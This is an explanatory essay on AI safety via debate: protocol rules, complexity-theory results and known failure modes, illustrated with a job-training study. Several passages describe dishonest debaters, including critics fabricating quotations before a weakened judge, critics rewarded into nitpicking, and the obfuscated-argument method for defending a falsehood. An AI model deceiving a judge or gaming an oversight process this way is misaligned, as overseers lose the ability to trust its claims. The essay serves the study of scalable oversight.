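Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie to a judge when the players were skilled. This is weak evidence about harder questions, because every pixel has a definite colour and many disputes do not reduce to a fact that clear. Later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that AI debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer to a question about a short story than when defending a wrong one.

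### When the judge should decide

In another of the 2018 examples, the question is where the judge should go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other answers Bali. The judge might choose Bali at once because it sounds warmer. The first debater then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Now Alaska looks better, until the second debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

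The judge could have felt certain after the second statement and again after the third, each time because she had overlooked something, so she should not end the debate as soon as she feels sure. It should end when one debater resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change her mind. A debater also loses if it abandons its original answer halfway through, for example by switching to Hawaii.

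Developers can check whether debates last long enough by asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If the final statements still change which side the judge favors, the method is not working.

Some questions are too hard to settle in a debate of reasonable length. A debater may say it doesn't know the answer, and the judge should reward it if it successfully argues that its ignorance is justified. On the holiday question, it might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. The opponent could rebut this by naming an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets.

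A debater can sometimes demonstrate that a question is too hard for the debate to settle. Suppose the question is who would win a board game with perfect play, and the debate allows only 100 moves. One debater says that 100 moves will not be enough, and then plays to delay its defeat. If the opponent wins within the limit, the question was answerable. Otherwise, the debater has supported its claim that the question could not be settled in 100 moves.

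If debaters did not have to justify claims of ignorance, they could answer "nobody knows" to every question. Developers would notice if judges accepted this answer too often, because the debates would become useless. They might not notice the opposite mistake, in which a debater should have admitted ignorance but its opponent could not show that.

Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, similarly lets the judge leave her verdict at 50-50 if one debater has argued much better but has not fully made its case. Bowman accepts that many debates will remain unresolved, as long as the judge is right when she reaches a confident verdict.

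### A debate about the job-training study

The official now asks for a debate about the job-training study and its figure of €1,250. The agent that wrote the study acts as author, and a second AI system acts as critic. Suppose the fault this time is in a different line of code from the one described earlier.

The critic points to line 2,417, which removes the 200 participants who dropped out of the course, while the comparison group keeps all 1,000 of its members. The critic argues that dropouts are often people who would struggle to find work anyway, so removing them makes the course look more effective than it is.

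The author replies that the bias is in the opposite direction. Most of the 200 left because they had found a job, so the study excludes some of the programme's successes, and the true effect is probably larger than €1,250.

Both explanations are plausible, and the official cannot choose between them by thinking harder. But the records should show that the people who left earned less than those who stayed if the critic is right, and more if the author is right. The critic says that, on average, the 200 leavers earned €7,000 and the other 800 participants earned €13,250, and it names the column that holds these figures.

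The official can calculate both averages in a spreadsheet. They match the critic's figures, so the average for all 1,000 participants is 0.8 × €13,250 + 0.2 × €7,000 = €12,000. The comparison group also earned €12,000 on average, so the estimated effect is zero. The author has no good reply left and resigns.

The official has settled the dispute without reading the rest of the code. She can reject the claim of €1,250 and postpone the nationwide programme. She still doesn't know whether the course works, because the study may have other faults that hide a real effect.

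### The same debate going wrong

Suppose instead that the rules allow one critique and one reply. The debate ends after the author replies that most of the people who left had found jobs. The official finds this reasonable and accepts a study that is wrong.

Privacy rules might also prevent her from opening the earnings records. If the critic then says the leavers earned €7,000 on average and the author says €15,000, she has to guess which to believe. A critic could even attack a sound study this way, by inventing a low average that nobody can check.

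The critic can also lose a debate it could have won by adding a weak objection. Suppose it also claims that the comparison group is older than the participants. The author ignores line 2,417 and shows that the ages match. Under the 2018 rules, refuting one of the critic's arguments is enough to win, so the author wins even though the study is still wrong. This verdict might teach the critic to leave out weak objections, but it would not help the official with her decision.

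Real debates between AI systems contain similar moments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one system solved mathematics problems, another criticised the solutions, and a weaker AI acted as judge. One problem asked for the smallest possible product of two sums that add up to 8. The solution relied on one of the sums being about 3.62. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that no permitted numbers could produce that sum. The judge checked the objection and ruled for the critic without finding the correct answer itself.

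In another debate, the critic falsely claimed that a correct solution mishandled a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, critics routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed.

### Assigned or chosen sides

Later researchers have changed the 2018 rules in several ways. Many assign each debater a side, as Irving and colleagues did in their own experiments. Researchers need one debater to lie so they can test whether an honest debater can beat any liar. If so, honesty is the best strategy, and debaters may not lie unless told to. Human players may also tell the truth out of habit.

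Bowman gave another reason when an audience member asked after his talk why debate could not work more like peer review, in which people argue for what they believe. He replied that one cannot assume an AI system will choose the side its evidence best supports. He compared the situation to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

A debater may argue poorly for an answer it would not have chosen. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) worried that their debaters, whose developers had trained them to be truthful, would drift towards the same position in different words. So they required each debater to keep to one consistent line of argument.

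In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let one system propose an answer and the other choose whether to agree with it. They wanted a fair comparison with consultancy, in which one system argues for an answer unopposed. If the consultant has to defend answers it would never have given, consultancy will do worse than it could, and debate will look better by comparison.

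Allowing a critic to agree has little effect, however, if the critic is rewarded only for disagreeing. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to present the strongest case against every solution. They rewarded both kinds when the judge rejected the solution, and both learned to attack and nitpick.

Assigning sides therefore makes sense in an experiment, where researchers need to know what happens when a debater lies. It makes less sense in training, because a system that often has to defend false answers is practising what its developers want to prevent.

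### Two rival answers or a proposer and a critic

Khan and colleagues gave the judge two possible answers, one correct and one wrong, with a debater for each. This makes the judge's task clear, and each answer can show what the other is missing, as Bali did for Alaska. But most work does not come with a competing answer. The employment office would have to commission a second 90-page study, and both studies might be wrong.

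In a proposer-critic debate, such as the one about the job-training study, one system gives an answer and the other assesses or attacks it. The critic does not have to produce a better answer. This format suits long outputs, but the judge also has to decide how much a flaw matters. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to rule only on whether the final answer was correct. A solution can contain a mistake and still end with the right number, so a judge who agrees that there is a mistake may still have to solve the problem herself.

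The wording of the question can reduce this difficulty. The official can decide fairly easily whether the study supports its claim of €1,250. Deciding whether the programme works is much harder, and the critic's objection does not settle it.

### The order of speaking

Under the 2018 rules, the debaters take turns, so each can respond to what the other has just said. Previous research had found that speaking order could bias judges towards the second speaker, so Carro and colleagues had the debaters write at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. They also repeated each debate with the arguments in the opposite order.

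Irving and colleagues had suggested both remedies, along with a third from the board game Go, in which the second player receives 6.5 extra points. Each has a drawback. A repeated debate gives the judge twice as much to read, and extra points work only if she can score the debate on a scale. Simultaneous statements treat both sides equally, but they may make the game harder for AI systems to learn, and a debater must wait a round to answer a new argument.

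In the human debates reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns. The judge saw each pair of speeches only when both were ready, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and the delay could have shown the judge who was dishonest.

### The number of rounds

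The simplest rule is to fix the number of rounds in advance. Khan and colleagues used three. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), two AI debaters accuse different suspects in a detective story. Each gives three speeches: one to reconstruct the crime, one to argue its case and one to rebut the other side. A fixed number of rounds makes debates easy to compare, but it may end one debate too soon and prolong another after the answer is clear.

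Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to end the debate. After each round, she stated how likely she thought each answer was. Her final score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability she gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. She lost 0.32 points for giving the correct answer a probability of 80% and 2.32 points for giving it 20%. An extra round improved her score if it raised that probability from 80% to 83%.

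This scoring encouraged judges to report their real beliefs and to continue only while they expected to learn something. They still stopped too early in 33% of the debates they got wrong, either after a single round or immediately after changing their minds. The debaters then had no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning. Requiring another round whenever the judge changes sides would be a sensible safeguard.

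More rounds do not always help. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, while Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped a weakened judge. In the job-training debate, the useful number of rounds depends on when someone mentions a fact that the official can look up.

### Length limits

Short statements save the judge's time and make debaters choose their best points. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words to hold human judges' attention. Khan and colleagues allowed 150, partly because AI judges tend to favour longer arguments.

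In the experiments on short stories, the length of speeches also affected how much of the story the judge saw. Michael and colleagues allowed 750 characters per speech, of which up to 250 could be quotations, so two speeches could reveal about 1.8% of an average story. Without limits, the debaters could eventually have quoted the whole story, and the judge could have read it and ignored their arguments.

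Irving and colleagues also saw short statements as protection against manipulation. They thought one short sentence was unlikely to persuade a judge to do something dangerous. If an attempt took many sentences, the opponent would have time to expose it.

The drawback of word limits is that some real flaws take a long time to explain. A critic can point to line 2,417 in a few words, but 100 words may not be enough to explain why two groups of people are not comparable. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, but they needed word limits to stop critics from dominating the debates during training.

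### Evidence that the judge can check

A debater that can invent evidence can lie much more easily. Khan and colleagues therefore gave their debaters a tool that marked a quotation as verified only if its words exactly matched the story. They told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

A genuine quotation can mislead if the debater leaves out the next sentence, but the opponent can quote that sentence in reply. The tool therefore does not have to detect misleading selections, as long as both debaters have access to the whole text.

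Other subjects need other kinds of evidence. Bowman mentions code that the judge can run and links to scientific papers. Kenton and colleagues instructed their judge to reject any solution that used an advanced theorem without proving it, because the debater might have made the theorem up. The detective-story debates relied on telling the debaters not to invent facts, a weaker protection because it works only if they obey.

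### Questions from the judge

The judge can also take part. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge spoke before the debaters in each round and could explain how she understood the dispute or ask either side to say more. Khan and colleagues tried something similar. Questions help the debaters address what the judge does not understand, and make it harder for them to avoid an awkward point. If the official had asked at the start what happened to people who left the course, she would have learned the decisive fact sooner.

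A judge who asks questions has to be available throughout the debate, whereas one who only reads the transcript can do so at any time. Elasky and colleagues omitted questions because they found no significant benefit in preliminary tests. Debaters can also learn what the judge believes from her questions, and a dishonest debater can use this to tell her what she wants to hear. Carro and colleagues recorded their judges' initial beliefs but did not show these beliefs to the debaters.

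### Scoring the debaters

If the judge only picks a winner, a debater that expects to lose has little reason to avoid a wild claim, because a crushing defeat counts the same as a narrow one. Irving and colleagues suggested that the judge could instead give one debater a score between −1 and 1, and the other the negative of that score. A debater that expects to lose would then have a reason to avoid claims that usually make it look worse.

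Kenton and colleagues asked their AI judge for eight separate verdicts and scored each debater by the share of verdicts in its favour. If six favoured the solution, its author received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Bowman describes rewards based on the judge's stated confidence, which require only one judgement but work only if the judge can say how sure she is.

### Debates without a judge

Many researchers use "debate" for a different method, often called multi-agent debate. Several AI systems answer a question, discuss their answers and then take a majority vote, with the aim of giving the user a better answer. Elasky and colleagues distinguish this from debate in which the debaters try to persuade a separate judge, whose verdict can serve as a reward signal.

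The difference matters because AI systems may agree on a mistake. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making the reasoning of AI agents easier to audit, warns that panels of copies of one model tend to agree too early. It has a critic look for faults and leaves the verdict to something outside the dispute, such as a judge or a formal checker. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which multi-agent debate did no better on reasoning tasks than a majority vote among the same number of answers.

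*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two stronger AI systems that disagree try to find the truth together, instead of defending fixed positions, before a weaker judge decides. Good colleagues settle disagreements in a similar way, and neither system has to defend a claim it thinks is false. But the judge has to trust that both systems are really looking for the truth, and Bowman assigned sides because he did not want to assume that.

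## Why a short debate can settle a question too large to check

The official rejected a study with 6,000 lines of code after checking two averages. That was sensible only if the one dispute she judged was a good guide to everything she had not read. Irving and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that it can be, under strong assumptions about the debaters and the judge.

### The tree and the path

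Theorists usually call the debaters Alice and Bob. Alice can open in many ways and Bob can reply to each opening in many ways, so the possible debates form a branching tree. With ten possible statements at each turn, there are a million different debates of six statements. The full reason for an answer may lie in the whole tree, because a good argument has to survive every possible reply. No judge could read the whole tree, but a single debate is one path through it and contains only six statements.

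The path two strong opponents take through the possible arguments is informative because each avoids the branches where it would do worse. A random path would tell the judge very little. Suppose Alice has two possible opening arguments, and Bob can refute only the first. Alice uses the second and wins. The judge doesn't need to hear the first argument, because Alice needs only one that holds up. Nor does the judge need to hear Bob's other replies to the second argument, because Bob would have used one of them if it had been better.

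The board game Go works the same way. Whether an opening move is good depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations, and someone much weaker than the program AlphaZero cannot judge its moves by looking at them. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play against the first until the game ends, and then even a novice can see who has the higher score. One game between perfect players would be conclusive, but between imperfect players it is only evidence, because the weaker player sometimes wins.

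Some arguments seem too long for a short debate because each step depends on the one before. Irving and colleagues suggest having Alice state what the first half of the argument establishes, then letting Bob choose which half to dispute. Repeating this ten times reduces a 1,000-step argument to a single step.

### Complexity classes in plain words

Complexity theory classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them as they get larger. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of AISI's research agenda, proposes using the theory to find out when oversight methods have desirable equilibria.

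In their analysis of debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, n. For a question of 100 symbols, a program that needs n³ steps takes a million, while one that needs 2ⁿ takes about 10³⁰. Theorists treat polynomial growth as manageable and exponential growth, as in the second program, as impractical.

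The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that such a judge can solve alone. NP contains those where she can check a solution somebody else has found. For example, drawing up a school timetable without clashes may be very hard, but checking that a finished timetable has none is easy.

Questions at the next level need an opponent who can challenge the first answer. Suppose a judge must choose the best of 1,000 holiday destinations and can compare any two, but has no time to compare them all. Alice names one, and Bob may name another. If Alice's choice is not the best, Bob names a better one and wins, so Alice can win only by naming the best. The debate needs only two statements, however many destinations there are.

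| Statements before the verdict | When the answer is "yes" | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The judge accepts the question by herself | P | Imitating correct answers |
| One, by Alice | Alice has a statement that satisfies the judge | NP | Rewarding outputs that a judge approves |
| Two | Alice has a statement that satisfies the judge whatever Bob replies | Σ₂P | A game of two moves |
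| A fixed number, n | Alice can win a debate of n statements | ΣₙP | A game of n moves |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | Alice can win a debate of that length | PSPACE | A game of variable length |

The classes with a fixed number of statements make up the polynomial hierarchy. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because a computer can reuse memory, some of these computations run for exponentially many steps. Complexity theorists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than P and NP. If it isn't, the comparison gives little reason to favour debate.

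### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

The proof is short because it relies mostly on a textbook theorem that any PSPACE problem can be written in the following form. The answer to a question q is yes exactly when there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃, and so on up to xₙ, such that H(q, x₁, …, xₙ) = 1, where H is a polynomial-time program.

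Now let H be the judge. Alice argues for "yes" and chooses the odd-numbered statements x₁, x₃ and so on, while Bob argues for "no" and chooses the even-numbered ones. If the right answer is yes, Alice has an opening that leaves her a winning reply to anything Bob says, and the same is true at each later turn. If the right answer is no, Bob has a reply to every opening that keeps him winning. So the debater with the right answer can always force a win.

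Debate before such a judge cannot settle questions outside PSPACE, because a computer could work out who wins by going through all the possible debates one at a time, keeping only the current one in memory. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying idea, which is older than AI debate, to work by Chandra and others in 1981.

### Counting primes with one check

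A judge asks how many prime numbers there are below 16. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice, one of the debaters, says seven. The judge could count these primes herself, but debate also works for ranges that nobody could count.

Alice has to split her total into one count for each half of the range. Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, Alice splits that count in the same way, and they continue until the range contains a single number.

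| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Her two counts | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 below 8, and 3 from 8 to 15 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 from 8 to 11, and 2 from 12 to 15 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 from 12 to 13, and 1 from 14 to 15 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 for 14, and 1 for 15 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice has now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Besides this, the judge only had to check that each pair of counts adds up to the total above it.

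If Alice had instead claimed five primes below 8 and two from 8 to 15, Bob would have disputed the first half. When a total is wrong and its two parts add up to it, at least one part must also be wrong, so Bob can keep disputing a wrong part until only a single number is left to check. If Alice had said six and given correct counts for each range, Bob would have lost whichever range he disputed.

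Each round halves the range, so doubling the range adds only one round. A range of 16 numbers takes four rounds, about a million numbers take 20, and about a billion take 30. For the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes 100 rounds and the judge tests one number of at most 31 digits. The best counting method Irving and colleagues knew of would need on the order of 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) steps.

The official could use this method to check the average earnings of the 1,000 people who took the course. Ten rounds of halving would lead to one person's record. But the debaters would have to calculate a total for every group they mention and describe each group so that she could identify it, which is a lot of work for a simple average.

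Halving also works for a simulation if each step follows from the last by a fixed rule. Alice states the result at the end and at the midpoint, Bob disputes one half, and they repeat this on the disputed half until they disagree about a single step. Halving fails when the steps involve chance. Alice could present a series of 100 coin tosses that all land heads. No single toss looks suspicious, but the whole series has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Fixing the random numbers in advance would solve the problem in theory, but Irving and colleagues doubt that practical systems could learn to play the resulting game, and they left the search for a better protocol open.

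### Cross-examination

Halving takes many rounds. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano proposed a faster rule called cross-examination. Alice sets out every step at once, Bob names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how much the judge has to read under such rules. They define a problem's Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) she must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict when the honest debater plays well.

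A computation can be represented as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each take two bits and produce one. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. If Alice's final result is wrong, there must be such a gate, because the result would be right if every value followed from its inputs. If her list is correct but contradicts the answer she is defending, Bob points to the final gate.

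The judge has to read which gate Bob named, which takes log₂(s) bits in a circuit with s gates. She then reads the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs, which adds three bits. The total is at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates (2²⁰) and 33 for about a billion.

The debaters could instead take turns tracing the result back through the circuit to a single input. The judge then reads one bit for each layer of gates, plus one. This is efficient for shallow circuits, but for a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 layers, the judge would have to read 1,001 bits, compared with 23 under cross-examination. Cross-examination does require Alice to write out a million values, which is worthwhile if computing time is plentiful and the judge's time is scarce.

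The judge must also read some minimum number of bits. If she reads k bits and lets each one determine where she looks next, there are fewer than 2ᵏ places she could ever look. If the answer to a problem depends on all of a million input bits, she therefore has to read at least 20 of them. Letting her choose at random where to look lowers that minimum by at most three bits.

The main result of Brown-Cohen and colleagues concerns PSPACE/poly, a class that extends PSPACE by also giving the judge a fixed set of notes of polynomial length for each length of question. They proved that these are exactly the problems a debate can settle with the judge reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The 2018 theorem already provides a debate with a polynomial-time judge. In the new version, Alice also writes out that judge's computation, gate by gate, and Bob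 names a gate that is wrong. The real judge then checks only that gate instead of doing the whole computation.

They estimate that a judge needs to read around 20 bits to settle a question of a million bits. This seems optimistic as a general rule, because the theorem only fixes how fast the number grows. If the judge's computation takes n³ gates for a question of n bits, the formula gives about 63 bits, which is still very little reading for a question of that size.

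Bits are also a poor measure of human effort. Pointing to one of the 6,000 lines in the job-training study takes 13 bits, but understanding that line may take an hour. Cross-examination also relies on an agreed rule that a faulty step can be shown to break. Line 2,417, which removed the people who dropped out, worked as its author intended. The mistake was in the choice of method, so the critic could win only if the judge had a standard for a fair comparison.

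A debate without cross-examination can also narrow a long proof to one step. In a 2018 example from Irving and colleagues, Alice says that the first mistake in a proof of several thousand pages is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. Alice cannot switch to an earlier lemma because she has committed to this one being the first mistake. The judge may not know what most of the words mean, but she might still see whether a conclusion follows from statements that both sides accept. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and they leave it to experiments to test whether people can judge this way.

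### Why one system is not enough

Bob may seem unnecessary, because a single untrusted system can convince a polynomial-time checker of any true statement in PSPACE by answering a series of partly random questions. This follows from the theorem IP = PSPACE.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, explain why the single-system methods don't help with human judgement. These methods manipulate an exact mathematical definition of the problem, and nobody has such a definition of a well-drafted contract. Developers can ask a person whether a clause is acceptable, but they cannot write down the rule behind the answer. The theorem is false for problems that depend on a "black box" of this kind, but two competing debaters can still keep the judge's work small.

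*How to Avoid Debate* (2026), however, presents methods that need only one system when a small fraction of wrong answers from the black box would not change the result, or when the black box has a particular algebraic form. Some human judgements may tolerate errors in this way, but a conclusion that depends on all its premises does not.

### The comparison with amplification

Debate grew out of an attempt to understand a related method called amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described in 2018. In amplification, a person splits a question into smaller ones, an AI system answers those by the same process, and the person combines the answers. Training then teaches the system to give the combined answer directly. In principle, amplification therefore explores the whole tree of smaller questions, with nobody attacking the answers, while a debate follows one path that two opponents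 choose. Irving and colleagues expected the two methods to have similar power, since PSPACE can be defined either by games of polynomial length or by splitting problems to a polynomial depth. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) changed the comparison slightly by placing amplification in a class at least as large as PSPACE, and debate with cross-examination in a class at least as large as amplification's. In practice, amplification needs somebody to think of the right smaller questions, whereas debate needs the opponent to find the weak point. For the 1,000 holiday destinations, amplification can compare pairs and then compare the winners, which takes ten levels of questions, while a debate takes two statements.

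### What the theorem assumes

The first assumption is that the debaters have unlimited computing power. To dispute the right half of a range, Bob has to know how many primes it contains, and the theorem assumes that he does. Finding the false branch can be the hardest part of the task. If a claim depends on 99 smaller claims, each of those on 99 more, and each of those on another 99, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. The judge checks only one of them, but Bob may have to search through many. Theorists including Li and colleagues have since looked for rules that also work for debaters with limited computing power.

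The debaters must also play optimally. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that training may not find a winning strategy even if one exists. Most earlier theory also assumes that the debaters know how the judge decides, but in practice they have to learn this from her verdicts.

In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly. The proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments. One argument proves the right answer whatever the opponent replies, while with the other, the verdict depends on the opponent's reply. The proposer has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weaker argument. If the opponent then gives a reply that helps the proposer, the proposer wins, has no reason to change, and keeps giving the wrong answer. Over 1,000 rounds, this leads to at least 250 mistakes on average.

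No sensible opponent would reply like that, but the reply is optimal under one common definition, which judges a strategy by its worst case. Against a perfect proposer the opponent loses every round whatever it does, so all its strategies are equally good by that standard. If the opponent instead tries to minimise the defeats it could have avoided, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5. Actual training rewards every win and would probably discourage the unhelpful reply. Still, the example shows that a proof about "optimal" debaters depends on what they are optimising.

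The third assumption is that the judge never errs on the final point. If she believes that 15 is prime, Alice wins even though her opponent argued honestly in the earlier rounds. The judge must also be right that the smaller claims settle the larger one. This is easy for counts, because the smaller counts only have to add up to the larger one. Irving and colleagues were not sure that the procedure would still give the right result when the evidence combines in a more complicated way.

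The theorem also lets its user choose a judge to suit the problem, but a human judge's abilities are fixed. In the comments on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), an essay that ranks oversight methods by complexity class, one commenter notes that people do not fit these classes well. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, while a person has a fixed limit of time and attention. A person can solve a small logic puzzle of a type that is very hard in general, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P.

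Another commenter objects, more seriously, that a proof about optimal play does not establish that real systems are safe, because no machine can play these debates optimally if no physical machine can solve problems outside P. The first commenter replies that it is still useful to know what would happen at the optimum. Both are right, and Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only". The theorem is more useful for ruling out bad rules than for certifying good ones, because there would be little point in training anybody to play by rules that let a liar win even against a perfect opponent.

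### When the truth does not win

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simpler kind of debate that can go wrong even when both debaters play optimally. In their model, the world is a long list of facts, and the question depends on some of them. Each debater reveals one fact per round. Lying about it would not help, because the judge could check. The judge starts with accurate odds and updates them correctly, except that she treats the revealed facts as if nobody had selected them. At the end she states the answer she now expects, and the debater whose answer is closer to hers wins.

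If a debate has at least as many rounds as relevant features, telling the truth is the best strategy, because an honest debater can reveal everything that matters without the opponent's help. If there is even one more relevant feature than rounds, the result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three ways this can happen.

A question can be unfair to one debater. Suppose the question is whether a machine passes all 12 of its safety checks, the machine is equally likely to pass or fail each one, and the debate has ten rounds. The machine in fact passes all 12. The honest debater reveals ten passes, and the liar talks about something irrelevant. The liar wins because two checks are still unknown, so the judge sees only a one-in-four chance that the machine passed them all.

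A debate can also remain unstable until the end. For example, if each sign error in a calculation reverses the result, an even number of errors cancels out. A judge who thinks errors are rare will believe after each new one that it was the last, so she will confidently change her mind every time.

The third problem is distraction. A liar can raise a point that looks damaging but has an innocent explanation, and the honest debater has to spend a round explaining it. Some explanations take several rounds, so a few such points can use up the whole debate.

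Questions are easier when the facts are independent pieces of evidence for or against a conclusion. Each debater presents its strongest ones, and the judge's error depends only on the difference between what the two sides have left unsaid. She can stop early if the losing side can no longer catch up. Suppose that side has been using its best arguments first, its latest one moved her by half a point on a suitable scale, and it has three rounds left. It can gain at most 1.5 more points, which isn't enough if it needs two. Debates also work well when a few facts matter much more than the rest. In one version of the model, where each feature can affect the answer half as much as the one before, the error is at most one sixteenth of the full range after 16 rounds, and about a thousandth after 100.

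These failures are consistent with the 2018 theorem, because the debaters in this model can only reveal single facts. They cannot make claims about many facts at once, like Alice's claim that there were three primes from 8 to 15. With such claims, one exchange settles the question about the safety checks. The honest debater says that the machine passed all 12, and the liar has to name one that it failed. The judge looks at that check and sees that the machine passed it. Debaters can count the sign errors by halving, as with the primes. Kovařík and Carey also consider such broad claims critical to the success of debate, because each one commits a debater to something that the opponent can later prove false.

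The model also suggests a warning sign that developers can check for without knowing the right answer, by holding the same debate twice with the speaking order reversed. When a debate does not lead the judge to the truth, the result often depends on who speaks last, since the other side cannot reply. Suppose reversing the order moves the judge's final estimate from 30% to 70%. Optimal debaters could then give any answer in that range, and at least one of those answers must be wrong by 20 points or more.

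## Rules against flaws that nobody can locate

The 2018 theorem applies to debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which of Alice's claims is false. Real debaters have limits, so Bob may be unable to find the mistake in Alice's argument even when he knows her conclusion is wrong. An argument is obfuscated if neither debater can feasibly locate its flaw. The rules described so far fail against such arguments, because the judge checks only one step and Bob cannot tell her which one to check.

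### What happened when people debated physics

Researchers met this problem in debates between people. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI looked for ways to get correct and helpful answers from experts when the evaluators are not experts (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*). The work led to debates in which one person defended the right answer to a physics problem and another defended a wrong one (Barnes and Christiano, 2020, *Debate update*). The judges had passed a short test of attention and critical reasoning, but had got at least one easy physics question wrong.

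At first, dishonest debaters could rely on fairly ordinary tricks. They could give vague answers and avoid their weak points, so the team made both sides list their claims and argue about one at a time. A debater could then make claims that were all true but misleading together, so the team let the opponent dispute whether the claims supported the answer. A debater could also use an ambiguous phrase and choose a convenient meaning later. To prevent this, the team let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that phrase.

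The team also had to change the scoring. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and a dishonest debater puts the chance at 99.99%. If the debater whose number was closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest one wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead scored debaters by how much evidence the outcome gave for one side's probabilities over the other's. Under that rule, an honest debater who says 98% scores higher on average, because the overconfident one loses heavily in the other 2% of cases.

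None of these changes stopped obfuscated arguments. To build one, a debater looks for a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The claim also has to support the answer and sound like something an honest expert would say. The debater argues that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it, then defends each of these points with more claims chosen the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough useful false claims to make the wrong answer look well supported.

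### One false claim among 1,024

Barnes and Christiano give an example from formal logic. Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement, A, that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true. She then claims both that A is true and that if A is true, so is F.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because it only concerns the case where A is true. Bob knows Alice has made a mistake, but he has only a 50% chance of disputing the right claim.

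Whichever claim Bob picks, Alice can split it in the same way. After ten rounds, the debate has reached one of 1,024 possible claims, exactly one of which is false. The judge checks that claim and finds it true 1,023 times out of 1,024. Bob can honestly say only that one of the claims must be false and that each has about a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

The judge cannot side with Bob just because he says the argument has a flaw he cannot locate, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. In both cases, she sees a long argument and a step that looks correct, and the debaters disagree about whether there is a flaw somewhere else. Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long. Two of them contained about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument laid out. The largest disagreement over any claim at the bottom was between roughly 100% and 96%, so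 the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

Bob can know that the conclusion is false because experts often reach an answer by a shorter route than the argument in front of them. A physicist may recognise the right answer from experience with similar problems, but that experience may not help her find the mistake in a chain of unfamiliar steps. In mathematics, a quick test can show that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has factors, without finding any. Alice claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. If he could always tell which, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, and there is no known fast method for finding one.

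Barnes and Christiano do not expect the factoring example to fool a judge, because Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether they exist. They found no such warning sign in the physics arguments. As far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. But they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so their findings are better evidence that the problem can occur than of how often it would defeat skilled debaters.

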